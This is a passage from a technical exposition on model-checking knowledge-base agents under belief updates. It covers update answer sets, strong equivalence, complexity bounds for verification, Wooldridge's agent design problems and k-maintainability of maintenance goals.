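| (KB, {¬alarm}, {alarm}) | alarm | alerted |
| (KB, {¬alarm}) | ¬alarm, safe | cleared |
| (KB, {alarm}, {¬alarm}) | ¬alarm, safe | cleared |

The two sequences at alerted are strongly equivalent, and so are the two at cleared. Both reports are facts, so the newest one rejects any earlier opposite report. Whatever the agent has heard, the next {alarm} makes it believe alarm, and the next {¬alarm} makes it believe ¬alarm and safe. The five sequences therefore form three classes. With three belief sets and two events, the bound d^(2|EC|) is 3⁴ = 81. The bound is loose partly because it allows for every combination of beliefs now and after each event, and most never occur.

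The finished graph has three nodes and six arrows. From each node, {alarm} leads to alerted and {¬alarm} leads to cleared. No arrow leads back to start, because the agent always has a report about the alarm after the first one arrives. Any finite or endless series of reports is a walk among these three nodes, so a model checker can decide the following formulas.

The formula AG ∼(alarm ∧ safe) is true at start. The agent believes alarm only at the node alerted and safe only at the other two nodes, so no walk reaches a state where it believes both.

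AF alarm is false at start. The check first marks alerted, where alarm holds, and then repeatedly marks every node whose arrows all lead to marked nodes. Start and cleared each have an arrow to cleared, which is unmarked, so the check marks no more nodes. The counterexample goes from start to cleared and stays there forever, as the guard repeats the all-clear. This loop represents what was an endless branch of different states in the infinite tree. The goal does hold under the stronger fairness assumption used for the mail agent, because {alarm} leads to alerted from every node.

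AG EF safe is true at start, meaning that the agent can always reach a state where it believes safe. It believes safe at start and cleared, and a single {¬alarm} takes it from alerted to cleared. The property was false in the earlier version of the agent, whose only events were {alarm} and the empty report, because nothing could end an alarm.

### A new event can separate merged nodes

Strong equivalence is relative to the event class, so adding events to the class can make a merge invalid. The event {¬alarm ← ¬alarm} could have this effect. *On Logic Program Updates* (Leite, 2012) classes any rule whose head also occurs in its body as a tautology, and under update answer sets such a rule can change what the agent believes.

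Take the two sequences at alerted and let the tautology arrive.

- (KB, {alarm}, {¬alarm ← ¬alarm}) has the single update answer set {alarm}. Under the guess {¬alarm, safe}, the tautology rejects alarm, but no other rule yields ¬alarm, so the guess fails.
- (KB, {¬alarm}, {alarm}, {¬alarm ← ¬alarm}) has the update answer sets {alarm} and {¬alarm, safe}, as before, because the guard's old all-clear can still yield ¬alarm.

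The first agent still believes alarm, while the second believes neither alarm nor safe. Before the update with the tautology, the two agents had the same beliefs, but their states were not 1-equivalent, so the node alerted must be split in two. The state in which the agent believes no literal needs its own node, which I call undecided in the table.

| Node | Literals the agent believes | After {alarm} | After {¬alarm} | After the tautology |
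|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | safe | alerted, no earlier all-clear | cleared | start |
| alerted, no earlier all-clear | alarm | same node | cleared | same node |
| alerted, earlier all-clear | alarm | same node | cleared | undecided |
| cleared | ¬alarm, safe | alerted, earlier all-clear | cleared | cleared |
| undecided | none | alerted, earlier all-clear | cleared | undecided |

There are now sixteen canonical sequences, one for each possible order of the latest copies of up to three different reports. They form the five classes in the table, while the bound has risen to 4⁶ = 4,096.

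Keeping the old merge would give the wrong result for AG(alarm ∨ safe), which requires that the agent always believes alarm or safe. If (KB, {alarm}) represented both alerted nodes, the tautology would appear to change nothing at any node, and the formula would come out true. In the correct graph it is false, and the events {¬alarm}, {alarm} and {¬alarm ← ¬alarm}, in that order, refute it. AG ∼(alarm ∧ safe) remains true because the agent believes neither at undecided.

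The tautology also changes how much the agent has to remember. With only the two original events, it could discard every report except the newest without affecting its current or later beliefs. Now an old all-clear can still matter. An agent that has received c + 1 alarms in a row has the same beliefs and the same last c events as one that received an all-clear before those alarms, yet the tautology affects only the second. So no c-bounded agent behaves like this one, however large c is, although the canonical sequences still yield a finite graph.

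Under the refined semantics, as Slota and colleagues extended it to strong negation, the tautology doesn't affect any sequence. It leads from each node back to the same node, and the three-node graph remains correct.

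## How much computation does the check need?

A finite graph is useful only if an algorithm can find it. Eiter and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a formula is true in a knowledge state when every part of the evolution frame is computable. This means that algorithms can recognize the possible events, carry out the policy and the realization assignment, and test whether the agent believes a rule. Even with these restrictions, no algorithm can decide the question for every frame.

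### A policy that can run any program

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It follows a fixed table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every machine and input whether the machine halts. Eiter and colleagues point out that the compilation of a knowledge state can simulate such a machine, so their problem is undecidable too.

A very small agent is enough to show that the check is undecidable in general. The agent starts with no rules, its vocabulary is the single atom halted, and its only event is the empty one. For a given machine M and input, the agent's policy responds to the n-th event by running M on that input for n steps and inserting the fact halted if M has stopped by then. Each run is finite, so the policy is computable. But EF halted is true exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could check every such formula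 would solve the halting problem.

After merging, this agent always has a finite graph. If M never halts, all the agent's states are strongly equivalent, so the graph has one node. If M halts after exactly a million steps, the graph has a million different waiting states and one state in which the agent believes halted. But no algorithm can work out the right graph for every M. A decidable check needs a computable limit on the number of nodes, not just a guarantee that the number is finite.

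An agent can also keep the machine's tape in its knowledge base. *Reactive Multi-Context Systems* (2016) does this with several knowledge bases that exchange beliefs as inputs arrive. One stores the tape, another stores the machine's state, and at each time step rules rewrite the tape at the current position. The check is difficult because the series of inputs can be endless. For finite series, *Multi-Context Systems* (2021) shows that the computation the check needs depends on how hard it is to reason in the individual knowledge bases.

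### What each restriction buys

Eiter and colleagues obtained the following completeness results for a finite vocabulary and rules without variables. They also assumed that the lengths of rules and events and the numbers k and c are polynomial in the size of the frame's description, and that the frame's components need at most polynomial memory.

| Type of frame | Conditions | Components with polynomial memory | Components with polynomial time |
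|---|---|---|---|
| Local | k-local belief operator, incremental compilation | 2-EXPSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |
| Bounded | contracting belief operator, c-bounded frame | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Bounded with few rules | the same, and only polynomially many rules can ever occur | PSPACE | PSPACE |

These classes come from the number of possible belief sets. Each place in a rule can hold a, ¬a, not a or not ¬a for some atom a, so with m atoms there are at most (4m)ᴸ rules of length L. A belief set is a set of rules, so exponentially many rules can give doubly exponentially many belief sets.

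With locality, there are at most doubly exponentially many classes of strongly equivalent states. But locality doesn't provide a short description of a state, so the algorithm has to store the whole series of events, which can be doubly exponentially long.

In a bounded frame there may be just as many classes, but each state is easier to write down. The canonical sequence of programs and the last c events are enough to represent a state, and they fit in exponential memory.

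If only polynomially many rules can occur, a canonical sequence fits in polynomial memory. Ten rules allow up to 2⁹ · 11! = 20,437,401,600 canonical sequences, but each is only an arrangement of ten rules, and a 35-bit counter can number them all.

The result for local frames needs one more condition. The agent that simulates M can use update answer sets, which are 1-local, and its compilation can append one program per event. Its policy runs in time polynomial in the length of the event series. This agent meets the published conditions, but verifying it is undecidable because its policy depends on an unlimited history, like that of the agent that counted prime-numbered events. The bounds hold if we also require k-equivalent knowledge states to be strongly equivalent. The frames that Eiter and colleagues built to prove hardness satisfy this requirement.

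Polynomial-time components help only in local frames, where the algorithm can build the entire graph in doubly exponential time and apply the procedure of Clarke and colleagues to it.

### Checking a graph without building it

For bounded frames, the graph may be far too large to store. The proof that less memory is enough relies on following one path at a time and storing only its current state.

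Let N be the number of classes. To check EF b, the algorithm guesses an event, computes the next state, tests whether the agent believes b there, and repeats. It can stop after N − 1 events, because a longer path would visit two strongly equivalent states, and we could cut out the events between them without changing what follows. The algorithm stores only the current state and a counter of about log N bits.

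To check a goal property AF g, the algorithm looks for a path of N events along which the agent never believes g. Such a path is a counterexample because it visits N + 1 states, so two of them are strongly equivalent, and repeating the events between them forever gives an endless path without g.

"Guessing" here means that the algorithm succeeds if some series of choices succeeds, which real computers cannot do directly. Savitch's theorem shows that an ordinary algorithm with memory proportional to f² can replace a guessing algorithm with memory f. To check whether one configuration of the guessing algorithm can lead to another within 2ⁱ steps, the ordinary algorithm tries every possible configuration as the midpoint. For each, it checks the first half of the route and then the second half, reusing the same memory. The recursion's depth is proportional to f, and each level stores one configuration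 of size f.

Formulas such as AG EF g contain one path quantifier inside another. The inner check runs again at each state the outer check visits, and it needs its own state and counter. If quantifiers are nested q deep, Eiter and colleagues bound the memory by (q + 1) · f², which is still polynomial if f is.

The method uses less memory but takes more time, because it computes the same states repeatedly. If the graph fits in memory, the designer should build the graph instead.

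### Quantified formulas as series of events

Even a better algorithm is unlikely to check bounded frames with few rules in polynomial time. Eiter and colleagues showed this by translating a problem known to be PSPACE-complete into the verification of such an agent.

That problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example is

∀x₁ ∃x₂ (x₁ ↔ x₂)

which means that for each truth value of x₁ there is a truth value of x₂ equal to it. This is true, since we can copy the value of x₁.

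In the translation, each event sets the value of one variable. The possible events are {0} and {1}, and the agent starts with the facts x₁, x₂ and c₁. The fact cᵢ indicates that the next event sets xᵢ. If the agent believes cᵢ, its EPI policy responds to an event as follows:

1. If the event is {0}, retract xᵢ and assert ¬xᵢ. If it is {1}, leave xᵢ as it is.
2. Retract cᵢ, and assert cᵢ₊₁ if there is another variable.

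After two events, the agent has assigned a value to both variables.

| First event | Second event | Agent believes | x₁ ↔ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0} | ¬x₁, ¬x₂ | true |
| {0} | {1} | ¬x₁, x₂ | false |
| {1} | {0} | x₁, ¬x₂ | false |
| {1} | {1} | x₁, x₂ | true |

Each ∀ becomes AX and each ∃ becomes EX, so the EKBL formula is

AX EX ((x₁ → x₂) ∧ (x₂ → x₁))

It is true at the start, because after either first event some second event makes the values equal. If we exchange the quantifiers, the Boolean formula ∃x₁ ∀x₂ (x₁ ↔ x₂) is false, and so is the matching EKBL formula with EX AX, because whatever the first event is, the second can differ from it.

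The same construction works for any number of variables. The agent's knowledge base contains only facts, and its beliefs are easy to compute, so simplifying the rules would not remove the difficulty.

This translation uses formulas with many nested quantifiers, but simple avoidance and goal properties are just as hard to check. Facts can record the cell contents, state and head position of a Turing machine that uses only polynomially many tape cells. The agent's only event is the empty one, and at each event the policy rewrites the facts to carry out one step of the machine. Since the environment has no choices, the agent has a single possible future, and EF accept and AF accept are both true exactly if the machine accepts. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the policy.

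Eiter and colleagues used a similar simulation to prove EXPSPACE-hardness for bounded frames. The addresses of 2ˡ tape cells can be encoded with l atoms, and the agent stores a separate rule for each cell that contains a 1. This explains why limiting the number of rules reduces the computation so much. But the simulation requires a belief operator designed for the purpose, so it does not show that bounded agents with update answer sets are this hard to check.

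### Where EPI policies belong

Checking an agent with an EPI policy and no variables is PSPACE-complete. The translation above shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard. It is also in PSPACE because an EPI agent can store its standing orders in the knowledge base, so its changes depend only on its beliefs and the newest event, and because its policy responds to only polynomially many different rules.

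An agent that accepts any rule can lose this advantage. With 20 atoms, 80 expressions may appear in a rule's body, which gives 2⁸⁰ possible bodies, more than 10²⁴. If the agent refuses rules with more than three expressions in the body, at most about 21 million rules remain. Under this limit, the number of rules grows only as the fourth power of the number of atoms, so a fixed limit on rule length is enough to keep it polynomial.

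### Comparing two update programs

Checking whether two update programs are strongly equivalent is easier than it looks. Update answer sets are 1-local, so we need to consider only one further program at a time, but there are infinitely many candidates, especially if new programs may introduce new atoms.

Eiter and colleagues proved that if some program reveals a difference, a small one does too. Suppose S is an answer set of the first update program followed by R, but not of the second followed by R. We can shrink R in three steps:

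1. Keep only the rules of R that help to derive S, and remove their default negations, which S already satisfies.
2. If several of these rules have the same head, keep the one that applies first.
3. Eliminate literals that occur in neither update program by replacing them with the bodies of the rules that derive them.

For example, compare the monitoring agent, whose only rule is safe ← not alarm, with a second agent that also has the rule safe ← patrol. This program reveals a difference:

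alarm ←

shift ←

badge ← shift

patrol ← badge

After it, only the second agent believes safe. Neither agent's rules mention shift or badge, so we can replace badge with shift in the last rule and then drop shift because it is a fact. The remaining program, with the two facts alarm and patrol, still distinguishes the agents.

In general, one literal that occurs in neither update program may have to stay, as may one extra rule if the second update program derives something not in S. The resulting set has at most one more literal than the two update programs contain, and the resulting program has at most one more rule than the set has literals. Together, this set and program form a short proof that the update programs differ, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Testing strong equivalence is therefore in coNP.

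Checking that no further program can separate two update programs is also coNP-hard. Given a Boolean formula F, let both update programs contain rules that choose a truth value for every variable. The first program also derives T whenever F is true, and the second contains T as a fact. If F is true under all assignments, no further program can separate them. If some assignment makes F false, sending that assignment as facts separates them, because only the second agent then believes T. The complexity is the same for dynamic stable models.

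A verifier can use this to merge nodes while building a graph. If the program an agent appends depends only on its beliefs and the newest event, two states with strongly equivalent update programs can share a node. The test may miss some merges when the event class is small, because it also covers programs that can never arrive.

### What the bounds rule out

EXPSPACE-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally. Algorithms with exponential memory can solve problems that algorithms with polynomial memory cannot, and a polynomial-time algorithm can use only polynomial memory. PSPACE-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%.

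We can now infer less about running times from the coNP-completeness of testing beliefs and strong equivalence. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about Boolean formulas, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. AI systems refuted this in October 2026 by finding a faster algorithm, though not a polynomial one. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the speedup does not extend to every NP problem, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Whether belief tests benefit depends on how compactly one can translate them into 3-SAT. The new algorithm may make little difference in practice, since *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, predicts that it will never beat the method that satisfiability solvers already use.

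All these bounds are for the worst case. The alarm agent with two reports, for example, had three classes, although the general bound allowed 81. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), also on Computational Complexity, notes that good tools now solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. A designer can reasonably try the check on a PSPACE-complete problem too, but it may not finish in time.

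Eiter and colleagues observed that existing model checkers such as NuSMV require the transitions to be described in a language that can be evaluated in polynomial time. Even for EPI agents, such a description could take exponential space. This is less of an obstacle to using these tools if the agent's beliefs are easy to compute.

### Cheaper cases

One way to reduce the computation is to use a belief operator that gives every program a single model, such as the well-founded semantics. For the program p ← not q, q ← not p, this semantics leaves p and q undecided instead of producing two answer sets. Under ordinary answer sets, a belief set can reflect any of a huge number of collections of answer sets, whereas a single model needs only one entry per literal. The algorithm can therefore store that model and the last c events in polynomial memory, and Eiter and colleagues conclude that the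 complexity for bounded frames drops from EXPSPACE to PSPACE. It does not drop further in general, because bounded frames with few rules remain PSPACE-hard under this semantics.

Eiter and colleagues left the search for polynomial-time cases to later work. Dekhtyar, Dikovsky and Valiev found some for a related problem, verifying temporal properties of multi-agent systems, in *Checking multi-agent systems behavior properties* (2002). They restricted the agents' programs and actions to obtain cases that deterministic or nondeterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and continued this work in *On feasible cases of checking multi-agent systems behavior* (2003). For evolution frames, the general question still appears to be open.

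However, the contracting property directly implies that some cases need less computation. In one such case, the agent inserts every event unchanged, its event class is an explicit list of e events, and its beliefs can be computed in polynomial time, for example because all the rules together are acyclic.

Checking a goal takes at most e + 1 belief tests. AF g is true exactly when the agent believes g at the start or after each possible first event. If the agent does not believe g at the start, and still does not believe it after some event E, the environment can keep sending E. Repeating an event changes nothing under a contracting operator, so the agent never believes g.

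For avoidance, only the latest copy of each event matters, so the agent can reach any of its possible belief sets within e events. A list of at most e events is therefore a short proof that AG ∼b is violated, so the problem is in coNP. It is also coNP-hard. Let the events assign truth values to the variables of a Boolean formula, and let the agent derive b if every clause of the formula is true and no variable has two values. The agent can then reach b if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

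If no rule contains either kind of negation, reasoning is monotonic, so avoidance can also be checked in polynomial time by adding all the events at once and testing for b.

| Agent | Avoidance AG ∼b | Goal AF g |
|---|---|---|
| inserts everything, rules without negation | polynomial | polynomial |
| inserts everything, acyclic rules | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| policy depends on beliefs, bounded frame with few rules | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

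Verification takes much less computation with an unconditional policy, but such a policy removes the agent's protection against harmful rules. The shortcut for goals works only without fairness assumptions, because it relies on the environment being able to send the same event forever.

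## Can an agent that meets the requirement be constructed automatically?

A failed check shows only that one policy violates the requirement. The designer can change the policy and check again, but perhaps no policy would succeed against these events. *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems* (Wooldridge, 2000) studies how hard it is to decide whether, for a given environment and task, there is any agent that is certain to succeed.

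### Environments, agents and tasks

In Wooldridge's model, an environment has a finite set of states with an initial state e₀, a finite set of actions, and a function τ. After a history e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, …, eₙ of states and actions, the agent performs an action αₙ. Given the history and this action, τ returns the set of possible next states, and the environment moves to one of them. A run is a history that can arise this way. An agent is a function from runs to actions, so each choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

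An achievement task specifies a set of goal states, and the agent succeeds if every run reaches one of them. A maintenance task specifies a set of bad states, and the agent succeeds if no run enters one. A successful agent therefore satisfies AF g for an achievement task or AG ∼b for a maintenance task, where g is true in exactly the goal states and b in exactly the bad ones.

*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) states explicitly that the agent must keep acting as long as any action is possible. Without this rule, an agent could complete almost any maintenance task by stopping at once.

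### Deriving the monitoring agent's policy

Construction is easiest in a history-independent environment, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Laurence and colleagues report that both tasks then take polynomial time. For a maintenance task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Delete all bad states.
2. Delete every state in which each possible action may lead to a deleted state.
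3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

If the initial state is not deleted, the agent succeeds by always choosing an action that cannot lead to a deleted state. For an achievement task, the algorithm starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds states in which some action leads only to states already added. A successful agent exists if the algorithm eventually adds the initial state.

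Suppose the monitoring agent can insert or ignore each report it receives. The possible reports are alarm, patrol and the manager's rule safe ← patrol, and the agent believes both safe and alarm only when it has stored all three. A state consists of what the agent has stored and the report that has just arrived. The environment chooses the next report.

An agent that is free to ignore anything can always refuse the last item that would lead to an undesired state. One resulting policy accepts the patrol and the manager's rule, then ignores a real alarm. This policy satisfies AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm), but nobody would want an agent that follows it. The designer can rule it out by requiring the agent to accept certain reports.

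| Reports the agent must accept | Stored combinations that the procedure deletes | What the agent has to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| none | all three items | whichever item would complete the set |
| alarm | all three; patrol with the rule | the rule if it has stored patrol, and patrol if it has stored the rule |
| alarm and patrol | every combination that contains the rule | the rule |

The last row gives the policy of accepting facts and refusing rules, which the designer chose by hand in the earlier example. The table also shows that no other policy works if the agent has to accept both facts, because once it stores the rule, the environment can send alarm and patrol.

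The same method works for any agent that appends programs to an update program if its belief operator is contracting and only finitely many rules can occur. The canonical form of the update program then serves as the state, although the number of canonical forms may be huge.

### Why dependence on history raises the cost

In general τ may take the whole history into account. Wooldridge proved that both tasks are then PSPACE-complete.

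The quantified Boolean formulas used earlier for EPI agents also show why constructing an agent is hard. We can represent ∀x₁ ∃x₂ (x₁ ↔ x₂) using an environment with the states 0, 1 and goal, and an agent with the actions 0 and 1. The agent's first action has no effect. The environment then moves to state 0 or 1, which sets x₁, and the agent's second action sets x₂. If the two values in the history are equal, τ then moves the environment to goal. The agent succeeds by copying the environment's choice. For the false formula ∃x₁ ∀x₂ (x₁ ↔ x₂), the agent has to choose first, so no agent succeeds.

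A longer formula needs more rounds but no more states. Each round has up to four combinations of an action and a reply, so twenty rounds allow more than a trillion histories. The function τ can return a different result for each one, and the agent may need a different plan for each. In a history-independent environment with the same three states, the agent would have only three situations to plan for.

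Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* uses a similar construction with Turing machines to prove that three states and two actions are enough for PSPACE-completeness. It also classifies all the smaller cases, with the same results for achievement and maintenance.

| States | Actions | Complexity | Who has a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | agent and environment |
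| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | in effect, only the agent |
| 3 or more | 1 | coNP-complete | only the environment |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | in effect, neither |
| 1 | any number | trivial | neither |

When the environment has only two states, one is the goal or the bad state. Until the environment enters that state, it stays in the other one, so the agent learns nothing from the environment's replies. The agent's plan is therefore just a list of actions, which is short enough to serve as an NP certificate.

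All these results assume that runs have limited length. Wooldridge considered only environments whose runs end after a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Stewart objects that this condition makes no sense, because "polynomial" describes growth across many environments and sets no limit for a single one. He replaced it with an explicit bound b on the number of actions and counted b itself toward the size of the input. The original proofs essentially still work with this bound. If runs may have up to 2ᵇ actions, which Stewart considers more realistic for maintenance, the complexity in the first row of the table rises from PSPACE to EXPSPACE.

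Without any bound, both problems are undecidable. The earlier proof, in which the agent's policy simulates a Turing machine M, still works if τ simulates M instead and moves to a state called halted once M stops. The agent needs only one action. It succeeds exactly when M halts if halted is the goal state, and exactly when M runs forever if halted is the bad state.

For achievement, searching through longer and longer plans will eventually find a successful agent if one exists. The environment has finitely many choices at each step, so an agent that always reaches the goal does so within some fixed number of steps. For maintenance, no procedure can confirm every case in which a successful agent exists, because it could also be used to confirm that any machine that runs forever never halts, which is impossible.

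### Agents with little memory

Even if a successful agent exists, it may be impossible to build, because the table listing its action for every history can be exponentially long. Laurence and colleagues therefore studied reactive agents, which choose actions from the current state alone. A reactive agent's table needs only one entry per state, although the environment's behavior may still depend on history.

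Suppose that the agent sets x₁, the environment sets y₁, the agent sets x₂, and the environment sets y₂. The agent makes each of its choices in a separate state. If the goal is x₂ ↔ y₁, an agent with full memory can copy y₁. A reactive agent cannot, because it is in the same state when it sets x₂, whatever the value of y₁. It has to fix all its values in advance, so the order of the quantifiers changes from ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ to ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₁ ∀y₂.

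This makes the design problem easier, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Laurence and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked with a coNP test. Here the proof is the agent's table, and the test checks whether all the agent's runs succeed. If the environment is deterministic, the problem is NP-complete for both reactive agents and agents with full memory.

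A k-reactive agent bases its choice on the last k states and the actions between them. With k = 2, the agent in the example can see how the environment set y₁, so it can copy the value. The complexity is the same for every fixed k, but the table grows exponentially with k. A designer can start the search with small tables, but if it finds nothing, an agent with more memory might still succeed.

### Returning to a desired state after interference

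Many agents have to maintain a condition that they cannot guarantee at every moment. For example, a customer service department keeps its inbox empty by dealing with messages as they arrive, not by stopping customers from writing. The requirement that the inbox always be empty (AG empty) is therefore too strong. Even the weaker requirement that it be empty infinitely often fails if messages arrive faster than the department can answer them. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) argued in *Maintainability* that requirements of this kind, known as stability, are too strong for many agents.

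Baral, Eiter and colleagues developed an alternative, k-maintainability, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. Roughly, whenever the environment does not interfere for k steps, the agent must get back to a desired state within those steps. "Maintenance" here means restoring a desired state, whereas in Wooldridge's tasks it means avoiding a bad one.

The definition separates the agent's actions from outside events, which can occur at any time and several times in a row. A control K assigns at most one action to each state, so it needs no memory. The closure of the starting states contains every state that the system can reach from them through any sequence of K's actions and outside events. The control k-maintains the desired states if, from every state in the closure, following K always reaches a desired state within k steps when no outside events occur.

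The closure also includes the states the agent passes through while it recovers. If an outside event interrupts a recovery, the agent gets a new window of k steps from the resulting state.

An example system has three states, a, b and c. It starts in a, the only desired state. An outside event can move it from a to b, and the agent can move it from b to c and from c to a. The closure is {a, b, c}. The agent needs two steps to return to a from b and one from c, so the system is 2-maintainable but not 1-maintainable.

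Now suppose that another outside event can move the system from c to a dead end d. The agent cannot get from b to a without passing through c, so the system is not k-maintainable for any k. This is true however rarely the event at c occurs, because the definition depends only on which events are possible.

The control can also affect how many steps the agent needs. Baral and colleagues tested a system with two buffers that hold up to ten objects each. Outside events add objects to the first buffer. The agent can move an object from the first buffer to the second, or process and remove an object in the second. In the desired state, both buffers are empty. Emptying two full buffers takes 30 steps. But if each buffer starts with one object and the agent always clears the second before moving anything, the second never holds more than one. The worst case is then ten objects in the first buffer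 and one in the second, which takes 21 steps to clear. The experiments confirmed that a control exists for k = 21 but not for k = 20.

### Turning the search into clauses

Baral and colleagues first translated the search for a control into propositional logic. One group of clauses requires that if the agent can reach a desired state from state s within i steps, then it can do so within i − 1 steps from at least one of the next states. Such clauses allow alternatives, and deciding whether they are satisfiable is NP-complete in general.

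The trick is to describe failure instead of success. Let fail(s, i) mean that the agent has no usable route of at most i steps from s to a desired state. If the agent's actions are deterministic, four kinds of clauses are enough:

1. fail(s, 0) holds for every state s that is not desired.
2. If s is not desired and fail(t, i − 1) holds for every state t that the agent can reach from s with one action, then fail(s, i) holds, for i from 1 to k.
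3. If an outside event can lead from s to t and fail(t, k) holds, then fail(s, k) holds.
4. If fail(s, i) holds, then fail(s, i − 1) holds, for i from 1 to k.

Each clause now has a single conclusion, so it is a Horn clause. An algorithm can apply Horn clauses until nothing new follows, without guessing. A control exists if and only if the algorithm does not derive fail(s, k) for any starting state s.

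For the three-state system with k = 2, the first clause gives fail(b, 0) and fail(c, 0). Since c is the only state the agent can reach from b, the second clause gives fail(b, 1). Nothing else follows, so a control exists. With k = 1, however, the third clause also gives fail(a, 1), because fail(b, 1) holds and an outside event leads from a to b. This rules out a control.

With the dead end and k = 2, the second clause gives fail(d, 1) and fail(d, 2), since the agent has no action at d. Because of the outside event, the failure at d gives fail(c, 2) and therefore fail(c, 1). Then fail(b, 2) and fail(a, 2) follow. The same happens for larger k.

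If a control exists, the algorithm can construct it from the result. For each state s where the agent has to act, it finds the smallest i for which it did not derive fail(s, i), then picks an action that leads to a state t for which it did not derive fail(t, i − 1). In the example, the smallest i is 2 for b and 1 for c. This number decreases with every action, so the agent cannot loop.

If an action can have several outcomes, the encoding needs extra propositions for the failure of individual actions. An action fails if any of its outcomes fails, and a state fails if all its actions fail. Both rules are still Horn clauses. The running time is proportional to k times the size of the system's description.

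If the designer only wants the agent to recover eventually, setting k to the number of states is enough. Baral and colleagues also present a faster procedure for this case, but the version in their manuscript can give a wrong answer. It first collects all states from which the agent can reach a desired state, then deletes any from which an outside event or every action leads out of the collection. Suppose the agent can move back and forth between s and t, and can also go from s through u to a desired state, but an outside event can take it from u to a dead end. The procedure deletes u but keeps s and t because each has an action leading to the other, even though the agent can no longer reach a desired state from either. The clauses for fail handle this case correctly.

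### The answer-set version

Baral and colleagues also wrote the search as a logic program that stays the same for every system. The designer supplies the states, actions and outside events as facts, and each answer set describes a control. The second clause needs some care, because it refers to every state that the agent can reach. In simplified notation, two rules with default negation express it:

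hope(S, I) ← move(S, T), not fail(T, I − 1)

fail(S, I) ← state(S), not desired(S), not hope(S, I)

There is hope at S if the agent can move to at least one state that has not failed, and S fails if there is no hope. A constraint excludes answer sets in which a starting state fails. Another pair of rules makes the agent choose one action per state:

control(S, A) ← option(S, A), not excluded(S, A)

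excluded(S, A) ← option(S, A), control(S, B), A ≠ B

These work like the rules p ← not q and q ← not p, with one answer set for each choice. A designer who prefers some controls to others can add constraints.

For buffers that hold up to 30 objects and k = 65, this method took 18 to 56 seconds to determine that a control exists on a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory, depending on the solver and on whether the program allowed for nondeterministic actions. Programs that first wrote out all the propositional clauses ran out of memory.

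### When facts describe the states

The construction takes polynomial time only if the input lists all the states. If the input instead describes each state by m true-or-false facts, there may be 2ᵐ states. Baral and colleagues prove that deciding k-maintainability is then complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This holds even if k = 1, all actions are deterministic and there is only one outside event. Such a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

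For comparison, checking a finished agent with an EPI policy and no variables is PSPACE-complete. Wooldridge's design problem is also in PSPACE, but only because its runs are short. In a k-maintenance problem, outside events can interrupt the agent any number of times, so a run may pass through exponentially many different states.

### If the interference never pauses

One objection is that k-maintainability guarantees nothing if the agent never gets k undisturbed steps. In the three-state system without the dead end, the agent always gets back to a, since no outside event can occur at b or c. But if an outside event could also move the system from c back to b, the environment could keep it away from a forever, even though the system would still be 2-maintainable.

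Baral and colleagues reply that the agent is not to blame in such a case. A cleaner who is sent away every time because the room is in use has not failed to do the job. A database that repairs itself after each update cannot become consistent while updates keep arriving rapidly, much as in a denial-of-service attack. The definition is meant to distinguish an agent that does its best from one that does not try, and a stability requirement would reject both.

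This is a good answer if the question is whether the agent is well designed, but an owner who needs the room to be clean also has to know that pauses of k steps will keep occurring in the environment. A small k is valuable because short pauses are easier to guarantee. The stronger fairness assumption used earlier for the mail agent would also be enough, if it covers the agent's own steps as well as outside events. Every path in a finite system then keeps returning to a desired state, by the same argument as before.

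Temporal logic can express k-maintainability if each state records whether an outside event has just led to it. Baral and colleagues propose a formula that requires that, at every moment, now or within the next k steps, the agent is in a desired state or an outside event has interfered. This formula is slightly too weak. It is true of the original three-state system for k = 1, because b itself counts as a state with interference. The correct version counts only interference after the present moment.

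Once the requirement is a temporal formula, general methods can be used to construct a program from it. Baral and colleagues cite an algorithm by Pnueli and Rosner whose running time may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also cite a 2006 algorithm by Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar that takes time cubic in the number of states and handles requirements of a special form: if certain conditions on the environment hold infinitely often, then certain goals must hold infinitely often too. The owner's assumption about pauses fits this form, with "the agent has just had k undisturbed steps" as the condition and "the room is clean" as the goal.

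## What happens when updates keep bringing in new objects?

The checks described so far, and the automatic construction of agents, start from a finite vocabulary. Suppose instead that an agent runs the order desk of an online shop. Each new order, such as o₁, brings new possible facts, such as Order(o₁) and Delivered(o₁), and nobody can list all the orders in advance. The agent can therefore have infinitely many belief sets, so merging strongly equivalent knowledge states no longer leaves a finite graph. EKBL can't handle this case either, because it allows variables only in formulas with finitely many instances.

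If the designer checks the agent with at most five orders, the result may not hold for six. For example, if the shop has five vans and promises each order its own van, the fault appears only with the sixth order. The designer needs a condition under which finitely many objects can represent all the others.

### Knowledge and Action Bases

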